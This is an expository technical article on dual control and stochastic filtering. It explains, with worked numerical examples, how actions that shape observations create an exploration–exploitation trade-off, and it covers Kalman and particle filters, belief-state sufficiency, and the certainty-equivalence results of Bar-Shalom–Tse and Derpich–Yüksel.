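# Stochastic filtering and the exploration–exploitation trade-off when actions determine what is observed

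## What changes when actions determine the observations

Stochastic filtering is the estimation of a hidden quantity from noisy data that arrive over time, as when a navigator works out a ship's position from imperfect bearings. Stochastic control is the choice of actions in a system that chance also affects. The two subjects meet when an agent (the person or device choosing the actions) must control a system while still estimating it, and the actions affect how good the estimates will be. For example, a doctor finds out how well a drug works by giving it to patients. Each action then affects both the immediate outcome and what the agent will know afterwards, and the action that is best for the outcome may provide little information. Statisticians and computer scientists call this conflict the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Control engineers have studied it since 1960 as dual control.

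### The parts of a problem

Suppose patients with the same illness arrive one at a time, and a doctor gives each one either a standard treatment or a new drug. The *action*, u, is the choice of treatment, and the *observation*, y, is whether the patient recovers. Each treatment has a fixed recovery probability, which the doctor may not know, and θ stands for such fixed unknowns. The *cost* is one for every patient who does not recover, and the *horizon* is the number of patients the doctor will treat. The *prior* is the doctor's probability distribution over θ before the first patient arrives. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything seen so far, such as "use the new drug until it fails twice, then go back to the standard treatment".

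*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) sets this problem out in full. At any point in the trial, the record can be reduced to four numbers, the successes and failures on each treatment. Together with the prior, these determine the doctor's *belief state*, the current probability distribution of everything hidden, given all past actions and observations. A *filter* is a rule that updates this distribution after each new action and observation, which in the drug trial takes little more than adding one to a count.

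The engineering case is a motor that turns a shaft. The engineer wants the shaft at position zero, and applies a voltage u to move it there. The position obeys

y′ = y + θu + e

where y is the position now, y′ is the position a moment later, θ is the strength of the motor, and e is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ². The cost at each moment is the squared distance from zero. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, uses the same equation to explain dual control. The engineer does not know θ, and describes it by a normal distribution with mean m (the best estimate) and variance P (how uncertain that estimate is).

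The position is the *state* of this system, meaning whatever changes over time and helps determine what happens next. Here the engineer sees it exactly. If the sensor were noisy, the true position would be a hidden state, x, and the belief state would have to cover both x and θ.

Each new patient starts afresh, so a bad choice for one does not harm the next, but the shaft stays where the last voltage left it. In *Dual Control Revisited*, Rantzer lists further differences between control and the statisticians' "bandit" problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options of unknown payoff: in control, measurements are often incomplete, and an action can alter later opportunities for learning.

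### Three kinds of information

In some problems, the agent's actions do not affect what it observes. A farmer who decides each morning whether to irrigate may consult a rain gauge, which gives the same readings under any irrigation policy, so no choice of action will improve the farmer's estimate of the weather. Much of classical statistics dealt with problems of this kind. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, observed that until shortly before then the theory had covered only experiments whose size and composition the statistician fixed in advance.

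In other problems, actions change the state but not the quality of the data. Suppose an engineer knows a motor's strength but measures the shaft's position with a noisy sensor. The engineer can calculate exactly how far a push moves the shaft and shift the position estimate by the same amount, so the error in the estimate is the same after a strong push as after none. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, describes the general version, in which the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian (normally distributed). The uncertainty remaining at each future moment enters the total cost, but no action can influence it, so the agent has no reason to choose an action in order to gain information.

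The difficult problems are those in which actions change what the data reveal. The motor of unknown strength is the simplest example, and two lines are enough to show it:

motor on: y′ = y + θu + e

motor off: y′ = y + e

With the motor off, θ has dropped out of the equation. The engineer can watch the shaft drift for a year and will know a great deal about the disturbances and no more than before about the motor. Åström gives the general rule for the variance of the estimate after one observation:

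P′ = σ²P / (σ² + u²P)

Setting u to zero gives P′ = P. With σ² and P both equal to 1, a voltage of 1 halves the variance and a voltage of 3 cuts it to a tenth. The reduction depends on how large the motor's contribution is relative to the noise, and the direction of the push doesn't matter because only u² appears.

The drug trial belongs to the same class, because a patient on the standard treatment provides no evidence about the new drug. Cohen, Knochenhauer and Merkel (2023) mention another such problem, from finance, in *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty*. A trader with a large order cannot directly observe how far trading moves the price, and has to estimate it from prices that the trades have already affected. Rantzer gives an example in which only a sign is unknown. An antenna should point at a target, and the signal strength shows how far off it is but not on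 which side. The controller has to move the antenna to find out, and may well move it in the wrong direction.

### The trade-off

In everyday terms, Rantzer defines exploitation as choosing the option that past experience rates best, and exploration as trying new options that may lead to better outcomes later. Ordering a favourite dish is exploitation, and ordering an unfamiliar one is exploration. The mathematical statement does without any such labels for actions. Let b be the belief state, and let J be the *cost-to-go*, the expected total future cost from a given belief state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. With n decisions left,

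Jₙ(b) = minimum over u of { expected cost now + expected value of Jₙ₋₁(b′) }

where b′ is the belief state that the agent will hold after taking action u and seeing the result. The action appears in both terms. It affects the present cost, and it affects b′, both by moving the system and by determining how much the next observation reveals. When no action can affect the quality of the data, the second of these influences on b′ disappears and with it any reason to explore.

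For the motor the first term is easy to write out. The expected squared position after a voltage u is

(y + mu)² + u²P + σ²

The middle part, u²P, is the cost added by acting on an uncertain estimate. When P is 1, a voltage of 3 adds 9 to the present cost, while a voltage of 1 adds only 1. The larger voltage also gives the engineer a much better estimate for every later decision. Whether the better estimate justifies the added cost depends on how many decisions remain.

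None of this requires a preference for novelty. Suppose the doctor estimates from long experience that 55% of patients recover on the standard treatment, but knows nothing about the new drug, so that every recovery rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The expected rate for the new drug is then 50%, so the standard treatment is the better choice if there is only one patient to treat.

Now let there be two patients. Giving both the standard treatment leads to 0.9 expected failures. If the doctor gives the first patient the new drug, the expected failures on that patient are 0.5, slightly worse than 0.45. But the result changes what happens next. If the patient recovers, Bayes' rule raises the drug's expected recovery rate to two thirds, and the second patient gets the drug too, with a one-third chance of failure. If the patient does not recover, the doctor returns to the standard treatment.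 The total is

0.5 + ½ × 0.333 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.892

which is a little below 0.9. The doctor who cares about nothing except the number of failures should start with the drug that currently looks worse. With three patients the advantage grows, to 1.275 expected failures against 1.35 for the standard treatment throughout. It is also easy to lose: had the standard treatment cured 60% of patients, a horizon of two would have been too short to justify the experiment.

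The gain comes entirely from the doctor's freedom to change later treatments in response to the result. After a bad result the doctor can drop the drug, so only one patient has had a slightly worse chance, while a good result improves the treatment of everyone who follows. If the doctor had to choose both patients' treatments in advance, the standard one would be best for both. *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1959) stresses this difference between choosing actions stage by stage and choosing them all at the start. The two procedures are equivalent when nothing is random, but generally not when chance plays a part.

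In this example, the first patient accepts a lower expected chance of recovery, and the second patient benefits. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) describes this conflict in real trials, where identifying the best treatment requires giving each of the other treatments to some patients, which limits how many can receive the best one.

*Certainty-equivalent control* treats the current best estimate as the truth, so the engineer replaces θ with m and applies u = −y/m. *Cautious control* minimises the expected cost at the next step, accounting for present uncertainty but ignoring future learning. For the motor, this gives the gentler voltage u = −my/(m² + P). *Probing* means choosing an action with a higher immediate cost because its result will be informative.

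An agent may still learn a good deal under certainty-equivalent or cautious control, since any nonzero voltage yields some evidence about the motor. DTU Compute's lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) call such learning under cautious control "accidental". Tse also distinguishes accidental from deliberate learning, and warns against too much deliberate learning because every probe disturbs the system the agent is trying to control. The distinction matters more in some problems than in others. In a simplified robot-control example, Cohen and colleagues found a substantial difference between certainty-equivalent control and a policy that accounts for future information.

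### Origins

The problem first appeared in medicine. In 1933 William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, proposed using the results so far to calculate the probability that one of two treatments was better than the other. The share of patients on each treatment would follow that probability and change as results came in. Thompson thought the method especially important where data accumulate slowly or "the individuals treated are valuable" (quoted by Jacko). *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) calls this the earliest rule for randomising patients in response to results. In the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), the statistician Don Berry notes that Thompson wrote of fixing the "fraction" of patients on a treatment, and leaves open whether that meant randomising them. Thompson did not think the rule optimal, but expected it to spare many people "otherwise sacrificed to the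 inferior treatment".

Robbins studied the question in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work. An agent has two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for each head. The agent only has to decide which coin to toss next, not say which is better. Robbins compared some simple rules by how much less they earn per toss, in the long run, than always tossing the better coin. Picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails loses at most about 17 cents. Robbins showed that the average loss can fall to zero if the agent tosses each coin at certain prearranged times, which go on forever but become increasingly rare, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better record. He did not solve the problem of how to do best over a fixed number of tosses. The problem already had a reputation for difficulty. Jacko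 quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that Allied analysts had spent so much effort on it during the war that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage".

Richard Bellman developed the general method, dynamic programming, which breaks a long decision problem into a sequence of single decisions. It rests on his principle of optimality, which is that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the situation it produced. The cost-to-go equation above expresses this principle. Bellman and Kalaba extended dynamic programming to agents who do not know the probabilities they face by treating the agent's beliefs as part of the state. In one of their examples, a random push of size 0 or 1 disturbs a system, and the controller does not know how often each occurs. Running counts of the zeros and ones seen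 so far are enough to preserve everything the controller has learned about the push from one decision to the next.

A. A. Feldbaum, working in Moscow, brought the question into automatic control. His *Dual control theory. I* (1960) introduced dual control and posed the design of a statistically optimal dual controller as a mathematical problem. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) described the two parts of the controller's task: trial actions "of a cognitive nature", and directive actions that bring the system to the required state. One control signal, such as a voltage, may have to do both. Cohen and colleagues identify Feldbaum's interplay of control and estimation with what later writers call exploration and exploitation.

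Dynamic programming solves Feldbaum's problem in principle, but Tse remarked that writing down the equation is only the start of the practical work. For most systems, no short list of counts or averages can summarise the belief state. Describing it may take infinitely many numbers, or a list that grows with every observation, and the agent would need a cost-to-go for each belief that could arise.

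## Updating beliefs when actions shape the data

To use the cost-to-go equation, the agent must be able to compute its next belief, b′. It does this with the filter, first predicting how its action will move the hidden state and then correcting that prediction using what it observes.

### Prediction and correction

Suppose the hidden state x can take a finite number of values, and b(x) is the probability that the agent now gives to each. A model of the system supplies p(x′ | x, u), the chance that the state moves from x to x′ under action u. It also supplies p(y′ | x′, u), the chance of observing y′ when the new state is x′ and the action was u. Prediction averages over the states that the system might be in now:

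b⁻(x′) = sum over x of p(x′ | x, u) b(x)

Correction is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the *likelihood*, the chance that this state would have produced the observation, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

b′(x′) = p(y′ | x′, u) b⁻(x′) / sum over all states z of p(y′ | z, u) b⁻(z)

The denominator is the probability the agent assigned to y′ before seeing it. In *A unifying vision of Particle Filtering and Explicit dual Model Predictive Control*, Flayac, Dahia and colleagues (2023) write the update as a single function of the old belief, the action and the new observation. If the state is continuous, integrals replace the sums, and in continuous time the two steps merge into a differential equation. A fixed unknown θ is a state that never changes, so the prediction step leaves its distribution as it was.

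For an example with numbers, take a device that sends packets of data over a channel, which is either idle or busy. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, use such a device, which finds out the state of the channel only by transmitting. The channel keeps its state from one step to the next with probability 0.75. If the device now thinks the channel is busy with probability 0.6, its prediction for the next step is

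0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55

If the device stays silent, it observes nothing. That is equally likely in both states, so the belief remains at 0.55. Now let the device transmit, and suppose (a small change to the original example) that the receipts are unreliable. A receipt comes back 90% of the time from an idle channel and 10% of the time from a busy one. If none arrives, the probability that the channel is busy becomes

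0.9 × 0.55 / (0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45) = 0.92

and if one does arrive, it falls to 0.12.

In the original version, where a transmission reveals the channel's state exactly, Mahajan and Mannan calculated when the device should transmit. In one case, each attempt carries a penalty equal to half the reward for a successful one, and a new packet arrives in a tenth of the steps. After finding the channel busy, the device should wait and try again at the seventh step. By then the probability that the channel is busy has fallen to 0.504, so the expected reward is still slightly smaller than the penalty. The probability would never fall below one half however long the device waited, so a device that transmitted only when it expected an immediate gain would never transmit again. The optimal rule therefore accepts a very small expected loss to find out whether the channel is free.

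### Why the policy drops out

The agent chose u for some reason, and it might seem that the filter should take the reason into account. Let h be the history, meaning all past actions and observations, and let π(u | h) be the probability that the policy picks u after h. The joint probability of being in x, choosing u, moving to x′ and observing y′ is

b(x) π(u | h) p(x′ | x, u) p(y′ | x′, u)

The new belief is this expression summed over x, divided by its sum over both x and x′. The policy's factor contains neither x nor x′, so it comes out of both sums and cancels. This requires that, given the history, the action's distribution does not depend on anything unobserved, as *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) spells out in one of its proofs. An agent that acts only on its own records satisfies this condition, even if it randomises its actions.

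Two doctors who start with the same prior about a new drug, give the same treatments and see the same outcomes must hold the same belief about it, even if one chose treatments by tossing coins and the other followed an elaborate plan. Their policies strongly affect which records they are likely to end up with, but not how to interpret a given record. Malikopoulos (2022) makes the same distinction in *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, where later beliefs depend on the action taken and not on the strategy that selected it. This makes planning much easier because, as Mahajan and Mannan explain, the agent can compare individual actions at a given belief instead of searching over complete policies all at once.

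The cancellation fails when whoever chose the action knew something that is missing from the filter's record. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and a physician who can see which ones gives the new drug to 80% of them and to 20% of the others. A statistician who sees only the prescriptions should assign probability 0.8 to severe illness in a patient on the new drug. Cancelling the physician's policy would leave that probability at 0.5, and the statistician would then wrongly attribute the sicker patients' poor recovery to the drug.

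Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe the opposite mistake. One of two boxes holds a prize, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one, so anyone watching can infer the prize's location from the expert's choice. Suppose a statistical model of the expert's behaviour chooses instead, without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks at random. If it then updates on its choice as though the expert had made it, it assigns probability one to the prize being in the chosen box, when the correct probability is still one half. The right and wrong formulas differ by one factor, the probability of the action given the hidden quantity. This factor belongs in the update for an informed expert's action but not for the agent's own. Ortega and colleagues note that control theory normally avoids the mistake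 because it treats an action as a label that selects a probability distribution, not as a random event that could be evidence.

The difficulty is harder to avoid with several controllers. In a two-device version of the channel problem, each device sees whether the other transmitted but not whether the other has a packet waiting. If the other device transmits whenever it can, its silence shows that it has nothing to send, but silence is weaker evidence if the device sometimes holds back. Each device therefore needs to know the other's policy to update its own belief. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) has to explicitly assume that beliefs are independent of strategies, which holds automatically for a single controller with a complete memory.

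### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, applies prediction and correction to a linear system with normally distributed noise. Take the shaft again, this time with a motor of known strength g and a noisy position sensor:

x′ = ax + gu + w

y′ = x′ + v

The disturbance w has variance q and the sensor error v has variance r. Both have mean zero and are independent of everything earlier. The fraction of the present position that persists is a, which is 1 for a shaft that stays where it is. The engineer's belief about x is normal with mean m and variance P.

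The predicted position is m⁻ = am + gu, and the prediction error is

x′ − m⁻ = a(x − m) + w

The term gu appears in both x′ and m⁻, so it cancels in x′ − m⁻. The predicted variance is therefore P⁻ = a²P + q, whatever the voltage.

For the correction, the engineer compares the sensor reading with the prediction. The difference, y′ − m⁻, is the *innovation*, the part of the observation that the current belief did not predict. It equals the prediction error plus v, so its variance is P⁻ + r, and its covariance with the true position is P⁻. When two quantities are jointly normal, observing one shifts the expected value of the other in proportion to the surprise, with slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the observed quantity. The variance of the other falls by the squared covariance divided by that same variance. Applied here, this gives

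m′ = m⁻ + [P⁻ / (P⁻ + r)] (y′ − m⁻)

P′ = P⁻ − (P⁻)² / (P⁻ + r) = rP⁻ / (P⁻ + r)

The fraction in square brackets is the Kalman gain. It is close to 1 when the sensor is much more precise than the prediction, and close to 0 when the reading is hardly worth having. Substituting for P⁻ gives the variance recursion

P′ = r(a²P + q) / (a²P + q + r)

in which neither y′ nor u appears. The engineer can calculate every future variance before switching the motor on. With a = 1, q = 1, r = 2 and a starting variance of 2, the sequence runs 1.2, 1.05, 1.01 and settles at 1, however hard the motor pushes and whatever the sensor shows. Separation in linear-quadratic problems rests on this fact.

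The variances are independent of the action u only if u enters as an added term with a known coefficient. If a strong push also shook the sensor, the measurement noise variance r would depend on u, and so would every later variance of the estimate.

### When the action sets the precision

With a motor of unknown strength, the action multiplies the quantity that the engineer wants to learn. Let the engineer see the shaft's position exactly, let y now stand for the change in position over one step, and set the noise variance to 1:

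y = θu + e

There is nothing to predict, because θ does not change. The innovation is y − mu = u(θ − m) + e, which has variance 1 + Pu² and covariance Pu with θ. The rule for jointly normal quantities now gives

m′ = m + [Pu / (1 + Pu²)] (y − mu)

P′ = P − P²u² / (1 + Pu²) = P / (1 + Pu²)

which agrees with the formula from Åström's *Adaptive Control* when σ² is 1. For P = 1 the results are:

| Action u | New variance P′ | Weight on the innovation | Standard deviation of the new mean, before y is seen |
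|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.89 |

The weights for voltages of 0.5 and 2 are the same. Let m be 1. After a voltage of 0.5, the engineer expects the shaft to move by 0.5. If it moves by 1.5, the innovation is 1 and the new estimate is 1.4. After a voltage of 2, the engineer expects a movement of 2, and if the shaft moves by 3, the new estimate is again 1.4. But the remaining variance is 0.8 after the voltage of 0.5 and 0.2 after the voltage of 2. A certainty-equivalent controller uses only the estimate, so it would choose the same next voltage in both cases.

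The variance rule is simpler still in terms of its reciprocal, the precision:

1/P′ = 1/P + u²

Each voltage adds its square to the precision, so the final precision depends on the sum of the squared voltages, not on their order or on the observations y. If the voltages are fixed in advance, the engineer knows exactly how uncertain the final estimate will be, though not what it will be. Under a feedback policy, later voltages depend on earlier observations, so the path of the variance is also random.

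Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, describe choosing u as choosing how much variance to remove. A finite action can achieve any reduction short of complete certainty, but the required voltage rises steeply as the remaining variance approaches zero. Reducing the variance from P = 1 to 0.01 takes a voltage of almost 10.

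### What no action can change

Actions determine how far the estimate is likely to move, but they cannot move it up or down on average. The innovation has mean zero under the agent's current belief, so the expected value of m′ is m for every u. The same holds for any correction by Bayes' rule. In the channel example, the device assigns probability 0.54 to no receipt and 0.46 to a receipt. Weighted by these probabilities, the two possible beliefs, 0.92 and 0.12, average to the predicted 0.55.

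There is a matching result for the spread. Before seeing y, the agent knows that m′ will have mean m and variance P − P′, so the expected value of m′² is m² + P − P′. Adding the new variance gives

expected value of (m′² + P′) = m² + P

whatever the action. With m and P both equal to 1, the total is 2. After a voltage of zero it consists of 1 from the squared mean and 1 from the variance. After a voltage of 2, the expected squared mean is 1.8 and the variance 0.2. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, prove the identity for unknowns with any number of components and point out its Bayesian meaning. The sum m² + P is the agent's expected value of θ², and θ² is a fixed quantity, so the agent cannot expect its opinion of it to change.

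Wang and colleagues apply the identity to problems with unbounded costs. If the cost of each step grows no faster than m² + P, and no action can increase that sum on average, then the total discounted future cost is finite and the cost-to-go equation has exactly one solution that grows no faster than m² + P. They prove this for a simplified model in which the innovation takes only discrete values, such as −1 and 1 with equal probability. The identity still holds in this model because it requires only that the innovation have mean zero and variance one.

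The identity also limits the possible reasons to probe. If the cost-to-go depended on the belief only through m² + P, learning would have no value, since every action leaves that sum the same on average. Probing can help when variance in the estimate m is less harmful than the variance P around it. This is plausible for the motor, because an engineer who learns that θ is larger than expected can turn the voltage down, while one who remains uncertain incurs the extra u²P at every step. The argument does not apply in the same form to a changing state x, because the prediction step alters m² + P.

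### Why the belief is a sufficient summary

Just as four counts replaced a complete medical record in the drug trial, m and P here replace the list of all past voltages and movements. Åström (1965) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. According to Bowyer (2021), who reviews the proof in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, controlling a system whose state is partly hidden is equivalent to controlling one whose state is fully visible, if the probability distribution over the hidden states is treated as the state. The problem with the partly hidden state is now called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

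Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions that any summary of the history must meet for this to work. Together with the action, the summary must determine the expected current cost and the probabilities of the next summary. The belief meets the first condition because the expected cost is the sum of the costs in each state, weighted by b(x). It meets the second because the denominator of Bayes' rule gives the probability of each observation, and each observation leads to exactly one new belief.

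The rest follows by backward induction from the last decision. With one decision left, only the expected immediate cost matters, so the best action and its expected cost depend on the history only through b. With two left, the agent minimizes the sum of the expected immediate cost and the expected cost-to-go at the last decision, and both again depend on the history only through b. The same argument extends to any finite horizon, so an agent that remembers only its belief can do as well as one that remembers the full history.

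Credit for the idea is somewhat divided. Bowyer believes Åström's paper was the first to use the space of beliefs, while Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978) credit Dynkin with showing that the state probabilities are sufficient. Yuškevič's *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information to a problem* (1976) extended the reduction to very general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones.

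Bowyer also notes that in Åström's model, the action affects how the state moves but not how the sensor responds to the state. The agent can still probe by steering the system to states that the sensor distinguishes well. In Sinha and Mahajan's formulation, the action can affect the observation directly, and the backward argument holds without change.

The summary is sufficient only if the filter has used everything the agent sees. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) counts past costs as part of the history because an agent that sees its costs may learn about the hidden state from them. The filter also needs either a correct model or a belief that includes the unknown parts of the model. Sinha and Mahajan point out that keeping only the last few observations, which requires no model, generally fails their conditions.

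The agent sometimes doesn't need to track the full belief. In the linear-quadratic problem, it can compute the covariance P in advance, so it only has to track the mean m. In the original channel problem, it only has to remember the last observed state of the channel and how many steps ago it observed that state.

### Beliefs that no short list can describe

A belief over n possible states can be described by n − 1 numbers, and a normal belief about one quantity by two. For the motor of unknown strength, two means, two variances and a covariance describe the belief completely, even with a noisy sensor. This works because the engineer knows u by the time of the update, so x′ = x + θu + w is linear in the pair (x, θ). However, the recursion for the variances now depends on u.

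Suppose instead that the engineer knows the motor's strength but not the coefficient a in x′ = ax + gu + w, and again has only a noisy sensor. Then a and x are both unknown, and the product of two normal quantities is not normal. The belief therefore stops being normal after the first step, and in general no list of numbers of fixed length can describe it exactly. With an exact sensor, the belief stays normal because a multiplies a known number.

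A belief can also have several peaks. In Rantzer's antenna example, the signal does not show which side the target is on, so the belief has one peak to the left and one to the right. Its mean lies between them, where the target almost certainly is not. Flayac and colleagues observe that Kalman filters need little computation and work well for beliefs with a single peak, but do badly when there are several.

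The usual remedy is a *particle filter*, which represents the belief by a large number of guesses, or particles, each a possible value of the hidden state. The common version repeats three operations:

1. Move each particle by simulating the system under the action u, with a random disturbance of its own.
2. Give each particle a weight equal to the likelihood of the actual observation at that particle's position.
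3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Moving the particles is the prediction step, and weighting and redrawing them is the correction. Suppose 1,000 particles represent the antenna's error, half 5 degrees to the left and half 5 degrees to the right. If the antenna stays still, any given signal is equally likely under both groups, so the split stays even apart from chance variation in the redrawing. If the controller turns the antenna 5 degrees to the right, the particles on the right are on target and those on the left are 10 degrees off. Suppose a strong signal has a probability of 0.9 on target and 0.1 at 10 degrees. If the controller then receives one, about 900 of the redrawn particles will come from the group on the right.

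More particles give a better approximation. Flayac and colleagues prove that, for one type of particle filter and under suitable assumptions, the average of the particles converges to the best possible estimate in mean squared error, and they give a rate of convergence. They needed their own proof because the standard convergence theorems do not cover quantities with no upper limit, such as a squared error. However, particle filters require a lot of computation, and Sinha and Mahajan consider them hard to run on the small processors in robots and similar devices.

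Resampling also causes a problem when the unknown θ is fixed. Particles for θ never move, so resampling can copy some values and lose others but cannot create new ones, and the set may shrink to a few values before the data justify it. Adding a small random shift to each particle restores variety but treats θ as if it drifted. Planning requires still more computation, because to judge an action by what it might reveal, the agent has to run the filter on hypothetical observations separately for each action it is considering.

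## Testing whether estimation and control can be separated

Running the filter on hypothetical observations for every candidate action takes a lot of computation, and some problems don't need it. If no action can change how much the agent will know later, the agent can ignore learning when it chooses actions. Engineers have therefore looked for conditions they can check before trying to solve the whole problem.

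### Three properties

*Separation* means that an engineer can build an optimal controller from an estimator and a control rule designed independently. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel (2022) define it more precisely as the existence of an optimal policy that uses the past record only to compute the expected value of the current state. This is a much stronger condition than the belief state being sufficient. Every problem of the kind described so far has an optimal policy that depends only on the belief, but that policy may have to account for how each action will affect the filter.

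Certainty-equivalent control takes the rule that would be best if the state were visible and there were no disturbances, and applies it to the current estimate of the state. *Certainty equivalence* holds when this control is optimal. Derpich and Yüksel trace the term to economics, where Herbert Simon and Henri Theil studied this property in the 1950s.

A problem has *no dual effect* when past actions don't affect the agent's uncertainty about the state. If they don't affect the error covariance but may affect finer features of the belief, the problem has no dual effect "of second order". The dual effect depends only on the system and its sensor, whereas separation and certainty equivalence also depend on the costs because they concern the optimal policy.

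Certainty equivalence can fail even when there is no dual effect and estimation can be separated from control. Suppose an engineer knows a motor's strength and has a noisy sensor for the shaft's position, and the penalty per degree is three times as large if the shaft stops to the right of zero as if it stops to the left. If the shaft were visible and there were no disturbances, the engineer would bring it exactly to zero. With a normal belief about where the shaft will stop, the best target is 0.67 standard deviations to the left, which leaves a one-in-four chance of stopping to the right. Certainty equivalence fails because this target differs from zero. There is no dual effect because the voltage doesn't affect the error variance. Separation holds because the engineer can calculate the safety margin in advance and then needs only the mean from the filter.

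### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem

All three properties hold in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, and one pass of backward induction is enough to see why. Take the motor of known strength g from the discussion of the Kalman filter,

x′ = ax + gu + w

y′ = x′ + v

and let each step cost x² + cu², where c is the price of using voltage. After the last action, only the final x² remains to be paid. Its expected value is m² + P.

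Suppose that at some later time the cost-to-go is K(m² + P) plus terms that no action can change. This is true at the end, with K = 1. One step earlier, the part of the cost that involves u is

cu² + K[(am + gu)² + a²P + q]

The variances P and q are only added on, so the best u is the same as if both were zero:

u = −[Kag / (c + Kg²)] m

This is the certainty-equivalent action. Putting it back into the cost gives

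J = K⁺(m² + P) + LP + Kq

where L = K²a²g² / (c + Kg²) and K⁺ = 1 + a²K − L. The term LP is the extra cost of acting on the estimate m when the true position is x. It will appear again at every earlier step, with the variance for that step. But the Kalman recursion for P does not contain u, so LP joins the terms that no action can change and the induction continues.

The formulas also show the separation. The recursion for K contains a, g and c but neither of the noise variances, while the recursion for P contains a and the noise variances but not c. An engineer could therefore design the filter and the control rule independently.

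With a, g, c and q all equal to 1 and r = 2, the error variance settles at 1, as before. K settles at 1.62 and L at 1, and the rule becomes u = −0.62m. The average cost per step is 2.62, of which 1.62 comes from the disturbances and 1 from the imperfect sensor. A better sensor would reduce the second part, but changing the voltage would not.

For a system with several state variables, LP becomes the trace of a fixed matrix times the error covariance. Derpich and Yüksel add that separation still holds when the noise is not normally distributed, as long as the system and sensor are linear. The best estimator is then generally nonlinear, but the agent can still subtract the known effect of its own actions from the data.

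### The Bar-Shalom–Tse theorem

In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse asked how far this extends. They kept the linear dynamics and the quadratic cost but allowed any sensor, so that the observation could be an arbitrary function of the state and some noise. Their theorem states that certainty equivalence holds for all admissible cost weights exactly when the actions have no dual effect of second order. (The weights on the state must be nonnegative and those on the action positive.)

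One direction follows from the calculation above. With a general sensor, the cost-to-go is still a quadratic part plus a remainder containing the present and future error variances. If no action can change those variances, only the quadratic part affects the choice of u, and the certainty-equivalent action minimises it.

Conversely, suppose certainty equivalence holds for every positive c. The certainty-equivalent action already minimises the quadratic part, so it minimises the total only if the remainder does not depend on u or has its minimum at the same action. Bar-Shalom and Tse ruled out the second possibility. The certainty-equivalent action changes with c, since the engineer uses less voltage when c is larger, whereas the remainder depends only on later costs. The two minima therefore cannot coincide for every c, so the remainder must not depend on u.

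Derpich and Yüksel found the gap in this argument almost fifty years later. The certainty-equivalent action is a multiple of the estimate m, so when m is zero the action is zero, whatever c is. The remainder could also have its minimum at zero.

Their counterexample has three time steps. The state moves according to

x′ = Fx + Gu + v

where the first state x₁ and each disturbance v are normal with mean zero and variance 1. At odd times the sensor always reads zero, which is no information. At even times it shows only the sign of the state. The first action therefore comes before the agent has learned anything. The estimate is zero, and so is the certainty-equivalent action.

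The action u₁ does affect learning. When F = G = 1, x₂ has mean u₁ and variance 2. If u₁ is zero, the two signs are equally likely, and seeing the sign reduces the variance to 0.73. As u₁ grows, the agent learns less from seeing the sign because it can already predict that the sign will be positive. The average remaining variance is 1.12 when u₁ is 1.41 (one standard deviation), 1.74 when u₁ is 2.83, and almost 2 when u₁ is very large.

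The part of the total cost that depends on u₁ is a positive multiple of u₁² plus a positive multiple of this remaining variance. Both terms are smallest at u₁ = 0. For the variance term, Derpich and Yüksel use the known result that the best way to divide a normal variable into two cells is to cut it at its mean. The second step is the agent's last decision, so information has no later use and the certainty-equivalent action is optimal there as well. Certainty equivalence therefore holds for all the cost weights in the theorem, even though the dual effect is present.

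The coincidence depends on the starting point. If x₁ had mean 1 instead of zero, the most informative action would be −1, which centres x₂ on the sensor's threshold. The certainty-equivalent action would be smaller in magnitude because the objective penalizes voltage, and the best action would lie between the two. The counterexample therefore shows that certainty-equivalent control can be optimal even when actions influence learning, but not that the dual effect is harmless in general. The other half of the theorem, which engineers use to justify the simple controller, still holds.

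### A weaker sufficient condition

Even that half can be stricter than necessary, because it requires the error covariance to be the same for every possible record of observations and sequence of actions, including action sequences that no sensible controller would choose.

Derpich and Yüksel prove that a much weaker condition is enough. There need only be a set of policies that contains both an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one, such that the average error covariance at each time is the same under every policy in the set. The proof repeats the backward induction but considers only policies in this set. The error term is then constant, so the certainty-equivalent action again minimises the remaining terms.

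In their example, the sensor is exact when the state is within a distance M of zero and noisy beyond that. The disturbances are bounded. Suppose the state starts within 1 of zero, no disturbance exceeds 1, and the best feedback rule for a fully visible state halves the state at each step. Under that rule the state never gets further from zero than

1 + 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 3

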